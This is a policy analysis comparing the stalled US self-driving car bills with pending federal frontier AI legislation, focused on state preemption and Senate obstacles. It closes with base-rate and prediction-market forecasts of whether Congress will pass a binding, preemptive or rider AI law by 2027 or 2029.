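Blind people and wheelchair users wanted self-driving cars, which most of them could not yet get, and their organizations asked Congress to speed up their arrival. No group seems to have made a similar request for frontier AI. Anyone can already subscribe to a leading model, so nobody is waiting for a federal law to make one available.

The groups that have organized mostly want protection from AI. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, released a letter against the moratorium whose signers included school superintendents, composers, musicians and a union of Google workers. Patients who hope for new drugs would be the natural counterpart to the disability groups, since the FRONTIER Act weighs a model's expected benefits against its risks. But the bill would not decide whether a hospital or laboratory may use AI.

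The support that sympathetic, well-organized disability groups gave the car bills does not carry over to AI. This probably matters little, because their support did not get any of the car bills passed.

### State law and the missing federal standard

The car bills would have barred states from regulating how well the software drives, even though NHTSA had no standard of its own yet. Feinstein was still objecting to this in December 2018, after the sponsors had conceded most other points.

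The AI bills have drawn the same complaint from more opponents. More than 130 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They approved of some of the draft's rules but wrote that the ban on state regulation "is the heart of this proposal. The rest is wrapping." Over 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led their letter, so the opposition was not purely partisan.

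The draft would have frozen state laws on developing any AI model, but its federal duties would have applied only to frontier developers. The state lawmakers wrote that it would override state laws without putting a federal framework in their place. That is fair for smaller models but wrong for the largest developers, which would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

Narrowing the clause won over some critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the July bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, which had complained that the June text would stop states from adopting even light transparency rules, was also won over. In 2018, by contrast, the rewritten car bill lost support within a week.

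The July bill would leave a shorter gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones than the car bills would have. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that starts preemption when the federal duties begin. The car bills had no comparable fix, because their federal duty depended on a safety standard that NHTSA still has not written.

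It will be harder to settle whether federal law should be a floor that states can exceed or a ceiling that they can't. The AFL-CIO and its allies insist on a floor, while Londoño and other supporters of preemption want a single national law. No wording can fully satisfy both. This cause carries over strongly to AI, while the missing standard carries over only in part.

### Substitutes for a statute

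Because companies, NHTSA and the states could all act without a new car law, Congress could put the matter off.

AI developers also need no new law to release a model. The states have supplied some of the missing rules, which has made opponents of preemption harder to persuade. Before California passed SB 53, even a weak federal law would have been better than no law, but safety advocates now have to compare any federal proposal with SB 53.

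NHTSA's powers were a good enough substitute for a self-driving car law that companies could base their plans on them. But an AI company that fears another export order like the one against Anthropic's Fable 5 has a reason to want a statute with hearings and time limits, such as the FRONTIER Act.

Substitutes for federal law, such as state bills and executive orders, carry over in part from cars to AI. They make delay tolerable for state lawmakers and for a White House that can act alone, but riskier for the companies. They have not stopped Congress from working on AI legislation so far. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft appeared within weeks of Illinois's audit bill and a White House order on AI security.

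### Senate time and must-pass bills

The car bills got neither floor time in the Senate nor a place in a must-pass bill.

Thune now leads the Senate himself, which removes one of these problems until Democrats take over in January, but he still needs 60 votes. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Semafor, 2026), Gold called Thune's negotiations with Cruz and Klobuchar the most likely route to a law in 2026, and reported that Cantwell had posted her concerns about them on X.

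Attaching preemption to must-pass bills has not worked either. In 2025, opponents organized against adding it to the defense bill before anyone had published a text. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any language in the bill that would block state AI laws. A rider is most likely to pass when few people care about it, and thousands of union officials, state legislators and advocates now watch for this one.

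Suhas Subramanyam defended the FRONTIER Act in July as a bill "that can actually pass this Congress", according to a release from Rep. Obernolte's office. Four months later its sponsors were still revising it. The Senate's obstacles carry over strongly from cars to AI, but they would shrink if Democrats abolished the filibuster.

| Cause | Car bills | AI bills | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
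| Lawsuits | Sponsors never settled arbitration and the right to sue | Published bills leave developers open to suits but shield auditors | Weakly |
| Jobs | Unions protected drivers | Unions defend state laws on workplace AI | Strongly for broad preemption, less for a narrow bill |
| Beneficiaries | Disability groups supported the bills without moving them | No comparable group | No |
| Preemption | States would have lost power over driving software | Unions, consumer groups and state lawmakers want a floor | Strongly |
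| Missing federal standard | The gap could have lasted indefinitely | The July bill's gap could last about a year | In part |
| Substitutes | NHTSA and the states made delay tolerable | State laws do this; export controls alarm companies | In part |
| Senate procedure | Too little floor time, and no larger bill would take it | 60 votes needed, and riders have failed twice | Strongly |

### How AI differs

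National security is the clearest difference between cars and AI. Supporters of the car bills often mentioned competition with China, but nobody thought a state needed secret intelligence to license a robotaxi. According to Stan, Cruz has said the Senate AI talks are about biological and nuclear threats. The leading experts on such weapons work largely in federal laboratories and agencies, so a state would struggle to test whether a model can help build one.

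*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) lists federal expertise as one of three usual reasons for overriding state law. Its example is nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, which most state agencies could not match.

Their history also suggests that an accident can help a bill. Reactor accidents in the 1960s contributed to the creation of the commission, and well-known medical device failures helped produce the 1976 device law. The Tempe crash hurt the car bill because the bill would have removed state controls without adding much federal control. An AI bill that gives the federal government new emergency powers can gain support from an incident, as the FRONTIER Act did in July. But the incident also helps opponents of the bill's preemption clause, who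 can ask why Congress would weaken any protection after a scare.

AI has no counterpart to NHTSA, which had 50 years of practice and could still order recalls when the car bills failed. The June AI draft would have strengthened CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, but would not have given any federal agency the power to block an AI system's release, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Without an existing regulator, a statute is more necessary but also harder to write, because Congress has to decide who the regulator is.

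AI also lacks settled technical standards to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would have each prospective auditor propose its own tests and methods, and the government would have to revoke an auditor's license if new technology made them obsolete. By contrast, NHTSA can measure a car's stopping distance in much the same way from one decade to the next.

Developers also sell models nationwide from the first day. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a model costs a great deal to build and little to serve to each additional customer, which favors one set of rules. They put self-driving cars among the AI uses where states have traditional advantages. An AI developer that cannot accept a state's rules would have to block customers in that state or change the product for everyone.

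Another difference is that carmakers mainly wanted relief from existing rules, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked Congress to let the government block risky training. Sponsors of binding rules therefore have an ally in the industry, but the industry is not united, and xAI has challenged two state laws in court. Some advocates also distrust any bill that a leading company likes. The groups that signed the Demand Progress letter saw the June draft mainly as a favor to the industry.

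Finally, AI changes faster than Congress usually works. The 2017 car bills would still make sense today with minor edits, but the House sponsors of the AI bill added an emergency procedure in seven weeks. The speed of change encourages members to act, but it also gives them reason to fear locking in a mistake. The joint Economic Policy Institute letter argues against a ceiling because a fixed federal rule that states cannot exceed would soon be out of date.

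### Did the failure of the car bills cost lives?

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that Congress should take the car bills as a warning. They say Congress could have made self-driving cars far more common from 2017 on, but groups using scare tactics stopped it. They cite more than 278,000 road deaths between 2018 and 2024 and say earlier deployment would have prevented many of them, though not all. They think more than 1,500 pending AI proposals, many from states, are doing similar damage, and they want states to stop regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

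They are broadly right that delay causes harm, and that people hurt in crashes a better driver would have avoided do not know to complain about the delay. Waymo's record suggests that its cars prevent injuries.

Their history is less reliable. They write that the effort "fell apart in 2017", but the sponsors did not give up until December 2018. Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan* reported in 2018 that the bill would almost certainly pass if it reached the Senate floor. That July, more than 100 organizations, including General Motors, Intel and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, urged Congress to make it a priority.

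The bill stalled over particular terms, such as preemption with no expiry date, that its sponsors were slow to change. Alarming slogans about crash-test dummies might have explained a collapse in its first months, but the bill outlasted them.

Frazier and Thierer also call the objections to preemption "all rubbish", arguing that states would have kept most of their control over road safety, but they complain that the bills did not go far enough against restrictive state rules. If the bills would have overridden those rules, states had good reason to object. Otherwise, passing the bills would have opened few new markets, and it is hard to see how they would have saved many lives.

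Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 of them die on the roads, a little over one death for every 100 million miles. Waymo had covered about 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. At the average rate for human drivers, that distance would have resulted in three or four deaths. To prevent 1% of a year's road deaths, driverless cars would need to cover more than a hundred times as many miles in one year as Waymo has in its history.

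The exemption cap did not hold the fleet to its present size either, since Waymo has not needed an exemption. The argument is stronger when applied to the future, because a state that refuses driverless service will harm its residents more as fleets grow, and a federal law that overrode the refusal could save lives. But this supports a law that would open such states to driverless service, which the 2017 bills might not have done.

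Frazier and Thierer's warning about delay applies poorly to frontier AI, because none of the state frontier laws keeps a model away from people who might benefit from it. The warning fits better where a state restricts a useful application, such as a medical tool, because the people harmed by a delay can be identified.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same field. It lists self-driving cars with telecommunications and data privacy as areas where federal and state governments share control, and argues for governing AI the same way. The car record offers some support, since California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road almost a year before NHTSA settled with the company. The record also shows a drawback of Hung's approach, since some states will refuse to allow the technology when they share control.

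### When Congress has overridden state rules before

Fu and Phillips-Robins, who look at a wider set of technologies, find that Congress seldom blocks state law without replacing it with a federal rule. They find a deal most likely when companies fear many state rules more than any single federal one, and when supporters of regulation will settle for that one rule. The best time for a deal is after state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched.

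This account fits the car bills well. The industry wanted a single national rule, but robotaxi companies could operate under differing state rules by choosing where to start. The other side would have given up state driving standards without getting a federal one in return.

Nutrition labeling is the best example of a successful trade of strict federal rules for preemption. By the late 1980s, food had become a national business and numerous states were considering labeling bills, so manufacturers asked Congress for one rule. The first Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state officials expected weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Legislators responded with strict rules that states could enforce but not change, and the administration accepted preemption. The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this solution, since it would let state attorneys general sue under the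 federal law. Critics dispute whether its rules are strict enough for such a trade.

The bargaining can take years, as it did over car emissions. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s. Carmakers had opposed them, and then argued that Los Angeles smog was a special case and no other state needed to copy California's limits. Once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the industry called for a national standard. In 1965 Congress gave the executive branch power to write emissions rules, and two years later it overrode the states' rules. Only California could ask for a waiver, so the companies faced at most two standards.

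Congress created the federal authority first and removed state power afterwards. The car bills of 2017 and the FRONTIER Act reverse that order or try to do both at once. A waiver for California might also suit AI, since California's law is already in force and New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. It would keep the law of the state with the most experience and spare companies a third or fourth set of rules, but New York and Illinois would have to give up laws they have just passed.

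Congress can move quickly against one state's law, as it did with labels for genetically modified food. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labels and substituted a much weaker national requirement. Fu and Phillips-Robins stress that Vermont was not an isolated case. About half the states had similar proposals pending, and Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them. Experts also broadly agreed that the foods posed no extra risk.

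Colorado's AI law looked like the closest match in September 2025, when Fu and Phillips-Robins published their article. Colorado has since revised it, and it did not prompt a wave of similar laws. Frontier AI laws did spread. Three states were considering bills then and three now have statutes, but the statutes closely resemble one another. Experts agreed that the risk from modified food was imaginary, but they do not agree that the risk from AI is. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, could make its law the outlier if developers find them much more burdensome than California's disclosures.

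By their tests, the moment for a bargain on frontier AI has probably arrived, since state laws have multiplied and most have not yet taken effect. But they also warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the nuclear commission and the Food and Drug Administration, and companies that want one rule may dislike the one they get. The November proposals would bring federal rules without relief from stricter state ones, and food manufacturers and carmakers negotiated to get that relief.

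## What the record supports as a forecast

If the time for a bargain on frontier AI has come, Congress could still miss it, as it missed a similar moment for cars in 2018. How likely a law is depends on what counts as one. Newspapers would probably give the name "AI law" both to a system of mandatory audits and to one sentence in a defense bill about CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. It helps to separate three events:

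- a binding statute, meaning any federal law that puts enforceable duties on frontier developers, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents;
- a displacing statute, which does the same and also overrides state frontier laws such as California's SB 53;
- a rider, meaning a narrow provision on frontier AI in a must-pass bill, such as a legal basis for CAISI or a reporting duty.

Every statute that displaces state law also counts as a binding statute. A rider counts as binding only if it puts a duty on developers. The useful dates for a forecast are the end of 2027 and January 3, 2029, when the next Congress ends. President Trump's term ends 17 days after that Congress does, so he would have to sign or veto nearly any bill that passes by either date.

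### Counting from the car bills

If the present Congress ends without a national self-driving car law, Congress will have failed to pass one five times out of five. Taken literally, that record puts the chance of success next time at zero, which is too confident after five tries. A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace corrects for this by adding one success and one failure to the record. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it estimates the chance of success next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the car bills this gives (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%.

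As an illustration, if a binding AI statute starts with the same 14% chance, its odds are 1 to 6. Some evidence is specific to AI, such as companies asking for rules and the Senate majority leader negotiating them. If that evidence is three times as likely when a law is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 6, a probability of one third. The multiplier of three is a guess. Two would give 25%, and five would give 45%.

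The car bills are a reason to raise the odds of passage only modestly when a federal AI bill has support in Congress and the industry. A forecaster in October 2017 who had raised the odds for each sign of such support would have been very confident that self-driving car legislation would pass, but it stalled.

Signs of progress can also share a cause. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support a bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The same announcement probably influenced the White House and other members too. Treating three such signs as independent, and tripling the odds for each, would raise the probability from 14% to more than 80%.

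The five failures also overlap. Thune, Latta, Blumenthal and the trial lawyers argued about state law and lawsuits in one Congress after another, so the record looks more like one long dispute than five separate attempts. Counting it as a single failure gives a one-third chance of passage before considering any evidence about AI. How a forecaster counts the failures therefore matters as much as the evidence about AI.

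Car bills failed when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers (2017–18 and 2025–26), when Democrats held all three (2021–22), and in the two Congresses when the parties split the chambers, so party control doesn't explain the failures. From January, one party will control both chambers and the other the White House, which never happened during the car fights. Under that arrangement in 2016, a Republican Congress passed, and President Obama signed, the food-labeling law that displaced Vermont's.

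### Other comparisons

Committees approve only a small share of bills, but those bills are much more likely to become law than the rest. In recent Congresses, roughly 3% of all bills have become law and committees have approved roughly a tenth to a sixth, which implies that about a fifth to a quarter of approved bills became law, or a little more counting those folded into larger bills. The FRONTIER Act has not cleared a committee, but 3% is still far too low an estimate of its chances, because most bills introduced have no realistic sponsor or constituency behind them.

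Data privacy is the closest match to cars, and the hard questions there were also preemption and lawsuits. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have replaced most state privacy laws with one national law and given people a limited right to sue. Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak, and California's leaders objected to losing their own law. The bill never reached the House floor. In 2024 Cantwell wrote a successor with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. House Republican leaders disliked it, and that June the committee canceled its vote just before the meeting was to start.

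Congress has also passed technology laws. In 2025 it enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar had sponsored before they began negotiating over frontier AI. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a request. It puts no duties on companies that train models. The Senate passed the act by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a forecasting question for 2025, treated it as a law about publishing images, not one that regulates AI systems.

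The GENIUS Act, also from 2025, is a better guide to a frontier AI law because it regulates an industry that wanted federal rules. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, and requires issuers to hold safe reserves and report on them monthly. In May the Senate failed to end debate on it after Democrats withdrew their support. The sponsors changed the text, and in June it passed 68 to 30. The act lets smaller issuers choose a state regulator if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. A frontier AI law could borrow that compromise on state power.

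The crypto industry also wanted the CLARITY Act, a much broader bill on how to classify and trade digital assets. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. On October 10, 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave it a 5% chance of becoming law, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). So the industry got the narrower law from this Congress but probably won't get the broader one.

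Two technology bills from 2024 also had different outcomes. In April, Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, in a measure attached to a foreign aid package. In July, the Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91 to 3, but the House never voted on it.

| Comparison | Record | Estimate for the next try |
|---|---|---|
| Car laws, by Congress | 0 of 5 | 14% |
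| Bills approved by a committee | About a fifth to a quarter enacted | 20–25% |
| National privacy bills, 2022 and 2024 | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Frontier AI, counting only the present Congress | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| The seven technology bills above | 3 of 7 | 44% |

The estimates use Laplace's rule, except in the second row. The last row counts the CLARITY Act as a failure. The seven bills are the two privacy bills, TAKE IT DOWN, GENIUS, CLARITY, the TikTok law and the children's safety bill. A different choice of seven would give a different number.

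Relying on a single analogy has the same weakness, but worse. The car bills come to mind because they failed memorably over a dispute that also affects AI legislation. Someone who began with stablecoins would have described an industry that wanted rules and a failed vote that was quickly fixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) history by Fu and Phillips-Robins has the opposite bias, because Congress acted in most of its cases. It is good evidence of what a bargain looks like, but not of how often Congress reaches one.

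Repeated failure in Congress doesn't mean that legislation on an issue will never pass. On December 1, 2026, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes how the government approves building projects, and sent it to the president (The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026)). Earlier bills to speed up permits had a record much like that of the car bills. In 2022 Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, failed to attach his permitting bill to must-pass legislation. In 2023 Congress included modest changes to environmental reviews in the law that raised the debt limit. In 2024 a fuller bill cleared a Senate committee 15 to 4 and then died. The 2026 act passed in the short session after an election, when neither a car bill nor a frontier AI bill was ready for a final vote.

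The permitting case also suggests that a narrow rider can come years before a full statute. Bullock finds a slower version of the same pattern in electricity. Americans began using it at home in the 1880s, states started taking over regulation from cities in 1907, and Congress divided authority between itself and the states in 1935. AI is moving too fast for a 50-year wait to be a useful prediction, but if Congress usually divides authority piece by piece, as he argues, one comprehensive settlement is less likely.

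A bill's content also affects its chances. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked at state bills on frontier AI through June 2026. The modest ones, which mostly required what developers were already doing, became law, and the stricter ones did not. If Congress behaves like the states, it is more likely to require published frameworks and incident reports than a license.

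### Published forecasts and market prices

Written forecasts have become less pessimistic over two years. In early 2025, RAND researchers questioned 24 American experts, who grew more skeptical over three rounds. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. That November, Bullock thought the most likely result of the preemption fight was "that nothing will come of this opportunity". In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* still described "long odds".

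*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026, for NPR) reported that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate, but that doing so might take time. An August opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over preemption could derail a law. It also described another Senate bill, from Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

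Since the election, writers have mostly argued about what kind of law is possible. Londoño (2026) says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but need a bill that survives a veto, which he thinks favors a lighter one. Klaassen and colleagues expect the new Congress could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. They also note that technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, though investors may have worried about limits on data centers as much as rules for models.

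The clearest prediction about timing is Leicht's argument, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, that the best chance to pass a federal AI law comes right after the midterms and ends when the next primaries begin. If he is right, a bill that hasn't passed by early 2028 will probably have to wait for another Congress.

None of these writers gives a probability. Forecasting sites do, but none of their questions matches any of the three events at either date. The closest is *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* on Metaculus, which combines forecasts from volunteers. That question covers only the period through the end of 2026. A play-money market on Manifold follows it and reproduces its rules. To count, a statute or order must impose "at least one new AI safety requirement on any private entity" that develops or deploys AI models, and the requirement must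 depend on a model's general capability, not on how someone uses it. Because an executive order counts, a rise in the forecast may have little to do with Congress. A trader on Manifold reported a 12-point jump after the news in May that the White House was considering an order to vet new models.

A longer-term Metaculus question is whether there will be "a federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" before January 20, 2029, 17 days after the next Congress ends (quoted in Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). Forecasters put the probability at 35% in August 2025. It had fallen to 25% by that October, according to the list of questions beside sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025). By June 2026 it was back at 35%.

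The estimated chance that the government will have "formal veto power on the deployment of frontier AI" before 2028 rose more, from 10% to 30% between the same October and June. The June figures for both questions come from Metaculus' page for a third question, about whether American law will require outside evaluators to check some AI systems for the risk of a global catastrophe. That question is relevant to the auditors in the FRONTIER Act. Forecasters put the chance of such a law at 45%, but the deadline is 2035.

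The betting markets define AI regulation differently. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* copies the rules of Kalshi, an American exchange. To count, a law must forbid products that use large language models, limit how companies train them, block certain uses, or restrict trade in them. Polymarket's rules, in Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, replace the trade test with a requirement for human oversight. A law that only required safety frameworks and incident reports would probably not count on either site, but one keeping chatbots away from children might count on both.

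Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) is the closest match for a statute that displaces state law. It covers "a federal law that preempts state-level AI regulation", including narrow preemption but not executive orders. The law wouldn't have to impose any federal duties, so a bare moratorium would count.

| Question | Site | Date of reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
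| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | July 26, 2026 | 21% |
| The same question, traded with play money | Manifold | May 9, 2026 | 26% |
| Mandatory safety checks before January 20, 2029 | Metaculus | June 5, 2026 | 35% |
| Federal veto over deployment before 2028 | Metaculus | June 5, 2026 | 30% |
| Law preempting state AI rules by January 3, 2027 | Manifold | March 24, 2026 | 24% |
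| AI regulation law by January 1, 2027 | Kalshi, via ClearMarket | June 3, 2026 | 17% |
| AI safety bill by December 31, 2026 | Polymarket, via Orrery | May 18, 2026 | 30% |

These prices are old and all predate the election. Some of the markets are also tiny. The Kalshi market had attracted about $7,100 in total, and Polymarket had only about $1,900 on offer, so one modest bet could have moved the price. Manifold has a question on almost exactly the right event, whether a federal statute will preempt California's SB 53 by November 2028. But only one person had traded on it and the price was 50%, so it is uninformative.

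The same kinds of questions for 2025 all resolved to no, including Polymarket's, which is preserved in Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* By the end, RAND's forecasters gave a 1% chance of a law that year.

### Estimates

| Event | By the end of 2027 | By January 3, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding statute | 20% | 40% |
| Displacing statute | 10% | 20% |
| Rider | About a third | About half |

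These figures are judgments that start from the comparisons, which range from 14% to 44%. The 40% for a binding statute is near the top of that range because members of both parties have already written bills, some of the companies want a law, and a frightening incident could come at any time. It isn't higher because the new committee chairs will want to rewrite the bills, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Someone who gave the self-driving car record more weight could reasonably say 25%, and someone who thought AI was a different kind of problem could say 55%.

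A statute that displaces state law gets half the probability of a binding statute. Trump wants preemption, and Senate Republicans can filibuster a bill without it, so a law that leaves every state rule in place would be hard to enact. But Democrats will control the committees and have been moving toward a federal floor, which states could exceed. If Congress does displace state law, it seems most likely to override some state duties and keep others, as the stablecoin act suggests.

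Congress passes a defense bill almost every December, and a narrow frontier AI provision could be added as a rider. If the 2026 bill has a one-in-ten chance of including it this late, and the 2027 and 2028 bills each have a one-in-four chance, then the chance that at least one of them includes it is about a third by the end of 2027 (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) and about half by the end of 2028. Most of this probability is for testing or reporting provisions, since Congress has twice refused to use a larger bill to block state laws.

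### Signs that should move the estimates

| What happens | Binding statute | Displacing statute | Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate Commerce chair and the committee's senior Republican publish a joint text | Up | Up if it overrides state laws | Little change |
| A committee approves a bill by a wide margin | Up slightly | Up slightly | Little change |
| Senate leaders schedule a vote to end debate on a bill | Up sharply | Up sharply if it overrides state laws | Down slightly |
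| A leading sponsor withdraws, as Dingell did | Down | Down sharply | Little change |
| Trump endorses a specific bill | Up sharply | Up sharply | Up |
| Trump threatens to veto any bill without preemption | Down | Little change | Little change |
| Sponsors agree to keep state rules until federal duties begin | Up | Up | Little change |
| More states pass frontier laws that conflict with California's | Up | Up | Little change |
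| A court strikes down SB 53 | Down slightly | Down | Little change |
| An AI model causes serious harm | Up | Uncertain | Up |
| Neither chamber has voted on a bill by spring 2028 | Down sharply | Down sharply | Up slightly |

A lopsided committee vote for an AI bill will deserve less weight as a sign of passage than the news will give it. The same House committee approved the 2017 car bill and the 2022 privacy bill with almost no votes against, and neither became law. Senate floor time is much better evidence, because leaders rarely give it to a bill they expect to fail.

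If a court struck down SB 53, companies would have less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws, although safety advocates would press harder for a national law.

Before January 2029, abolishing the filibuster would let Democrats pass a bill without Republican votes, but Trump could still veto it. The change would matter much more after that if one party held Congress and the presidency.

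A self-driving car law in the next highway bill would be weak evidence that Congress will also pass an AI law that overrides state laws. The sponsors would have found wording on state power that Pallone, Cantwell and the industry could all accept, and two of those three would have to agree again on AI.
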